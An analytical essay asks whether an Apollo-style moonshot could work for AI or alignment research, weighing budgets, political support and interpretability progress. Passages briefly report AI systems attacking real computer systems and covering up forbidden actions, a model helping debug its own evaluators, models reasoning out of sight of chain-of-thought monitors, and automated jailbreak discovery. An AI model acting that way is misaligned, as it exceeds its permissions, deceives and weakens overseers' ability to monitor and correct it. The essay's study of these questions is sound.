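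OpenAI's Superalignment project resembled Apollo more closely. In July 2023, the company gave a new team four years to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The project had one goal, one deadline and one team in charge, but no public money. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, too early to test whether the deadline was realistic. Its end shows that a company's deadline means little if the company can withdraw its support. Congress would have had to abandon Kennedy's public promise openly.

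Anthropic, another AI company, uses "moonshot" for smaller projects. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explains that it publishes safety goals partly as a "forcing function" to make many departments work together. In February 2026, it set a goal of choosing and starting one to three "moonshot R&D" projects by 1 April. The projects would explore unusual ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

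Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes two projects that the company started. One was a small trial of how its staff would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. The other was a method of signing a model's outputs to prove which weights (the numbers a model learns in training) had produced them. The signature would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly changed the model.

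Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of the security trial by 15 May, but moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into a broader set of security improvements. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved both goals. It had built a prototype of the signing system that worked on its live service and had tried out isolated ways of working, though it had not concentrated on the physical security in the plan. In Apollo, by contrast, NASA adjusted other work to keep the date. Anthropic's choice may well have been better for security, but it means that "moonshot" here mainly describes ambitious research.

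A 2026 forum essay, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, starts from Anthropic's use of the word but draws a different lesson from Apollo. It attributes the programme's success to testing in steps, with review boards that could halt progress, and proposes the same for AI. Developers would have to pass defined safety tests at each level of capability before going further, and an independent body could stop them. Outside evaluators would get at least sixty working days with each leading model. Developers would also need independent checks before letting a model help with its own evaluation, a rule prompted by Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug the systems that evaluated it.

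*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* uses Apollo's tests, rather than its deadline, as a model for AI projects. It claims that NASA skipped no step and redefined no milestone to suit the schedule. That is too favourable to NASA, since all-up testing and the changed plan for Apollo 8 were both responses to delays. The long pause after the Apollo 1 fire is a stronger example, though NASA stopped only after three astronauts had died. Clinical trials and aviation, which the essay also mentions, are probably better models for independent checks before a disaster.

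### What Apollo's scale would mean today

Chessen and Martell estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, and put the same share today at $100 billion. American GDP now exceeds $30 trillion, so 0.4 per cent would be at least $120 billion. The 0.4 per cent estimate also fits Apollo's busiest years better than its average. The programme cost $25.8 billion over fourteen years, or less than $2 billion a year, and American GDP in the mid-1960s was about $800 billion. Apollo's average annual share was therefore closer to 0.2 per cent, or about $60 billion a year today.

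| Project | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo in its busiest years | At least $120 billion a year | 0.4 per cent of today's American economy |
| New AI data centres | Over $100 billion | Industry investment, with no period given |
| Genesis Mission, from partners | $2.5 billion | AI tools and computing |
| Genesis Mission, from government | About $770 million | The three sums for awards given above, if none overlap |
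| Alignment Project | £27 million, or roughly $35 million | Total funding announced |

IFP's figure for data centres leaves out salaries and many other expenses, so it understates private spending on AI. In the 1960s no company had a commercial reason to pay for a Moon landing. But private investors already fund AI on a scale comparable to Apollo, so a government that matched their spending would add to an existing effort instead of creating one. IFP suggests that the Department of Energy might do better to coordinate research and take on early risks than to try to lead in computing by itself.

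The argument from scale is stronger for alignment research. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund whose backers include Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. With £5.6 million from OpenAI, the fund's total reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A programme with Apollo's peak share of today's American economy would spend that in under three hours. AI companies also pay for their own alignment research, but even a hundred such funds would cost only about 3 per cent of what that programme would spend in a year.

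It is less clear how much more money alignment researchers could use well. The fund received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Many more researchers evidently want funding, but these numbers do not show how many of the rejected projects deserved it.

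## Whether an AI project could repeat Apollo

Apollo had a clear goal, a deadline and plenty of money, but it also had other advantages that a new project might lack. People who call for an AI moonshot usually attribute Apollo's success to the first three. They argue that a project in AI or AI safety would probably succeed too if a government or company provided the same things. This argument is weak because Apollo's other advantages may also have contributed to its success.

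### Logsdon's four conditions

In January 1970, six months after the first landing, Logsdon set out four conditions for starting another project of this kind:

- leaders know, with a high degree of probability, that the goal is technically feasible when they commit to it
- political debate has gone on long enough to show who supports the goal, who opposes it and how strong each side is
- a dramatic event, such as a crisis, creates an occasion for a decision
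- the people in power favour large government projects with distant benefits, and have the skill to pick the right moment

Kennedy could get a reliable answer about feasibility because he was asking an engineering question. Engineers had studied a Moon landing for several years and found no gap in knowledge that would prevent it. Logsdon thought goals that required people to change deep-seated behaviour were different, and he ruled out an Apollo approach to racial prejudice. But he was hopeful about many other problems. The physicist Alvin Weinberg had listed some that technology might at least ease, including poverty, air pollution and all-out war, and Logsdon added parts of health, education and housing.

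In 2019, Logsdon called his earlier comments "either remarkably optimistic or remarkably naïve, probably both". He argued that the Moon landing had needed no major innovation or change in human behaviour, and that very few other goals are like that. He was inclined to accept a view he had rejected in 1970, that Apollo was "almost unique". On this view, several circumstances had happened to coincide, so later governments could learn little from it.

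Logsdon retreats further than his reasons support. Even if few goals meet his four conditions, the conditions are still useful for finding those few. But he drew them from Apollo alone, and one success is not enough to tell whether all four were necessary.

### Is the goal feasible?

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask when a crash programme to build AGI would become feasible. They argue that this depends on how easily researchers can divide the problem into parts and work on them in parallel. In 1932, they argue, the United States probably could not have built an atomic bomb by 1935 with any amount of money, because physicists had not yet identified the separate tasks. By 1942 they had, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call this later stage a "runway".

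Governments can misjudge when they know enough for a large project to succeed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on a project aimed at what people now call AGI. According to Levin and Maas, the agency had only a primitive understanding of what that would take.

In 2020, they thought AI had probably not reached the runway either, partly because no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, though several technology companies could have afforded one. Companies now invest in AI on a scale comparable to Apollo, so by the same test AI now seems to have reached the runway. Investors can be wrong, but a national project to build AI comes much closer to meeting Logsdon's first condition than it did in 2020.

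The same spending also makes such a project harder to justify. Levin and Maas had in mind a programme ten to a hundred times larger than any existing one, which only the richest states could afford. Ten times industry's current spending on new data centres would be over $1 trillion. A project to use AI, such as the Genesis Mission, does not have to outspend industry, but its feasibility depends on the use.

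Alignment is much further from meeting the condition, because researchers haven't agreed on a method or a test of success. Nobody can yet list the tasks alignment would require, as Fleming's group did for the Moon landing.

Some researchers hoped to explain fully how a neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI, produces its behaviour. They could then, in principle, check whether it was pursuing aims its developers had not intended. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards this for years by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

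A complete explanation had proved difficult, but the team also had urgent reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. The change therefore doesn't prove that a complete explanation is impossible, though the team would have had less reason to make it if they had a reliable way to reach one.

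Other researchers have met similar difficulties. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a comparable change at Google DeepMind. According to *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026), the largest model that the Alignment Research Center believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, or weights. Leading language models have many billions. The center's researchers also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

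*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises encouraging work by the company Goodfire, which found that the individual units of a network are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations increased the model's error measure by only 2.9 per cent. It is unclear how far this applies to the leading companies' private models, and aligning a model would take more than understanding its parts.

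NASA changed methods too, when it dropped its preference for assembling a ship in Earth orbit, but its engineers understood the main steps of the routes it was choosing between. Alignment researchers do not know whether any of their current methods will work on much more capable models.

### Narrower goals

A supporter of an AI safety moonshot could reply that it need not solve all of alignment. Better security or better tests might be feasible now, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. In February, the company set a goal of building a better way to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. By January 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

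Anthropic met the goal in October. It compared its automated system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged this test itself, and weaknesses still have to be fixed after they are found. But the project had a clear goal, and the company had a technical approach in mind when it started.

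Anthropic had less success with an alignment goal due on 1 October. It planned to check its training data systematically against Claude's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, and to test its own alignment arguments thoroughly. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. It also did less testing than planned, and retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment.

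Staff could measure whether the automated system found better jailbreaks, but the alignment goal was mostly a list of activities, and completing all of them would not have settled whether Claude was aligned. Two goals at one company are a small sample, but they suggest that narrow safety projects can meet Logsdon's first condition, though several successful ones might not add up to a safe system.

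### Political support

By April 1961, Americans had been debating the purpose of their space programme for more than three years, and that debate had made a Moon landing the obvious goal for a larger programme. People have also debated AI for several years, and a project to use AI in science has clear supporters in universities, companies and national laboratories. There is no equally obvious project for alignment, and supporters of alignment work disagree about whether to pause development of the most powerful models or, as Hammond wants, build them early.

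Apollo also gave many people a material reason to support it. In 1965, Webb told President Johnson that 94 per cent of NASA's investment the year before had gone to private companies. An alignment programme would probably spread its money less widely, because it mainly needs specialist researchers and computing power.

*Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) includes Webb's figure and polls collected from earlier histories. The polls suggest that the public was less enthusiastic about Apollo than people now tend to remember.

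| When | What the polls found |
|---|---|
| Spring and autumn 1964 | 64 to 69 per cent favoured landing an American on the Moon |
| Summer 1965 | A third wanted to cut the space budget and 16 per cent wanted to increase it |
| About the start of 1969 | 40 per cent wanted to cut it and 14 per cent wanted to increase it |
| Summer 1969 | 53 per cent opposed sending people to Mars |
| 1973 | Only foreign aid had less support than space exploration |

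The Space Review's *The Apollo formula* claims that public support "rarely faltered", which is hard to reconcile with these poll numbers. Gisler and Sornette also overstate support when they describe 66 per cent of the public as positive in 1965. That figure includes everyone who did not want cuts, some of whom may have had no opinion. The questions also changed between polls, so the polls do not measure a single opinion over time.

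Support in Congress was steadier. Senate votes on Apollo's funding were formalities, according to The Space Review, and the House offered almost no opposition. But Congress cut NASA's proposed budget by 10 per cent in 1963, although the budget still grew, according to Logsdon's *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* in Issues in Science and Technology. Johnson later wrote that supporters had to justify the programme "year after year". An AI safety project might therefore survive without great public enthusiasm, but only if enough legislators kept funding it.

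### A crisis and the right leaders

Logsdon thought a crisis let leaders adopt a policy that was already well developed, as Kennedy did after Gagarin's flight, but was not a good time to invent one. He wondered whether leaders could manufacture a crisis, but was unsure that it would unite people as well as a real one.

Competition with China could prompt a national project to build AI, but it is less likely to prompt one for alignment, because a country that fears falling behind has a reason to build quickly. A serious accident might create more support for safety work, but that support could come too late to prevent great harm. Governments might also respond by restricting AI instead of paying for research. The incidents Lindsey describes led Anthropic to investigate its models more closely but have not produced a government programme on anything like Apollo's scale.

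Leadership is the hardest condition to judge in advance, because a leader's first announcement is little guide to whether they will persist. Kennedy ordered three major reviews of Apollo in 1963. In the last, officials considered slowing the program down, cancelling it, or giving up the landing but keeping the rocket. They finished a week after his death and recommended continuing. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it.

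### Differences that the conditions miss

Kennedy chose a date with about two years of slack. The leaders of an alignment project could not do the same, because they would need results before other people built AI that would be too dangerous without those results. If those people worked faster, the deadline would move closer. The United States would have lost prestige if it had reached the Moon late, whereas companies might release models that needed a solution to alignment before anyone had found one. Governments could create slack by slowing AI development, but that would take laws or agreements as well as research.

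The problem also changes while researchers work on it, whereas the Moon did not become harder to reach as NASA built its rocket. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make this method less useful. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

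Apollo also had a clear end point, but alignment may not. A model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly in a new situation, and its successor would need its own tests. If a safety programme lost its funding after one success, as Apollo did, that could leave later models without safety work.

Finally, NASA was Apollo's customer. Logsdon explains that the agency made the key technical decisions for Apollo and closely managed the contractors who built its designs. He thinks this approach is badly suited to Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, because private space companies have become so capable.

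The problem is greater in AI, where private companies design and own the leading models. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the heads of these companies decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people. A government could pay for a successful alignment method, but it would need contracts or laws to make the companies use it. Hammond's plan for compulsory cooperation at least addresses this problem, which a research fund alone cannot solve.

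### Later attempts to repeat Apollo

Logsdon supports his pessimism with a list of later projects. The War on Cancer needed scientific breakthroughs and needed millions of Americans to change their smoking habits. Plans for energy independence suffered from limited research spending and from foreign suppliers' close ties to American finance and government. Presidents George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush and Barack Obama announced ambitious space plans in 1989, 2004 and 2010, but none received the political support and money it needed.

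These failures had different causes. Cancer researchers lacked knowledge, as alignment researchers do now. The two Bush plans lacked sustained support, which is a more likely danger for Genesis. Obama's plan is an odd example of a failed imitation, because it moved away from the Apollo approach and towards new technology and international cooperation.

The New Atlantis uses "Apolloism" to mean the habit of setting a goal, picking a date and building a very expensive rocket. The magazine favours commercial spaceflight, so it is not neutral about government rockets. But it makes a fair point that later planners copied the visible parts of Apollo but lacked the Cold War urgency that had made its cost acceptable.

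In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could reach the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city neighbourhoods. He argued that more money and determination would not be enough, because people disagreed about what they wanted and often did not know what would work.

Alignment looks closer to the Moon landing because it is partly an engineering problem, but it has both of the difficulties Nelson described. Researchers lack a reliable method for aligning models, and developers, users and governments may want different behaviour from the same model.

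### Was Apollo a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette explain Apollo as a bubble, a period when shared enthusiasm makes people invest more and take greater risks than a normal calculation would justify. Politicians and engineers started this one deliberately, and each group's commitment encouraged the other. The air force doctor John Stapp had already strapped himself to a rocket sled to test how much deceleration a person could survive. The astronaut Gus Grissom said conquering space was "worth the risk of life" two years before he died in the Apollo 1 fire. Gisler and Sornette see some good in bubbles because they can produce discoveries that cautious investors would never fund.

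This account helps explain why interest faded so quickly after the landing. It explains the public's loss of interest less well, since public support was already falling by 1965. It also understates the importance of NASA having met its goal.

If Gisler and Sornette are right, a government cannot count on repeating Apollo by copying its budget and timetable, because it also needs enthusiasm that it cannot easily create. Their theory is especially awkward for AI safety because bubbles help ambitious projects by making people less afraid of risk, while a safety project needs people to take risks seriously.

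### The case for reusable ingredients

Mohsin (2026) is more hopeful. *The Science of Moonshots*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that planners can identify what made earlier projects succeed and use it again. Planners need a goal that anyone can define, a credible way to reach it, and an organisation whose leaders can take risks but must answer for results. Mohsin also wants each project to employ people who study how research works, so that they can measure progress and suggest changes.

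The Human Brain Project had the clear goal of simulating an entire human brain on a computer. It advanced neuroscience but ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without achieving that goal. Many scientists had warned from the start that the necessary technology was not close to existing.

But critics said much the same about the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 without a practical way to read all of human DNA. Its leaders first paid for faster and cheaper sequencing, and the project succeeded. A project can therefore succeed without a clear method at the start. Mohsin acknowledges that evidence on moonshots as a group is limited. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* likewise finds many unanswered questions about the value of sudden increases in research funding.

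The genome project is a good counterexample to Logsdon's claim that no large civilian programme since Apollo had succeeded, though he could object that it was too small to count. Levin and Maas put its cost at about $400 million a year for 13 years, in 2020 dollars, compared with about $80 billion a year for a project that took the same share of the economy as Apollo did at its peak. But the genome project's success also shows that a project can achieve an ambitious goal without Apollo's budget.

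The Human Genome Project may be a better model for alignment than Apollo, because its leaders treated developing the missing technology as their first task. But they could measure whether sequencing was becoming faster and cheaper. An alignment project that followed their example would have to develop measures of its progress before it could sensibly promise a date for solving the whole problem.
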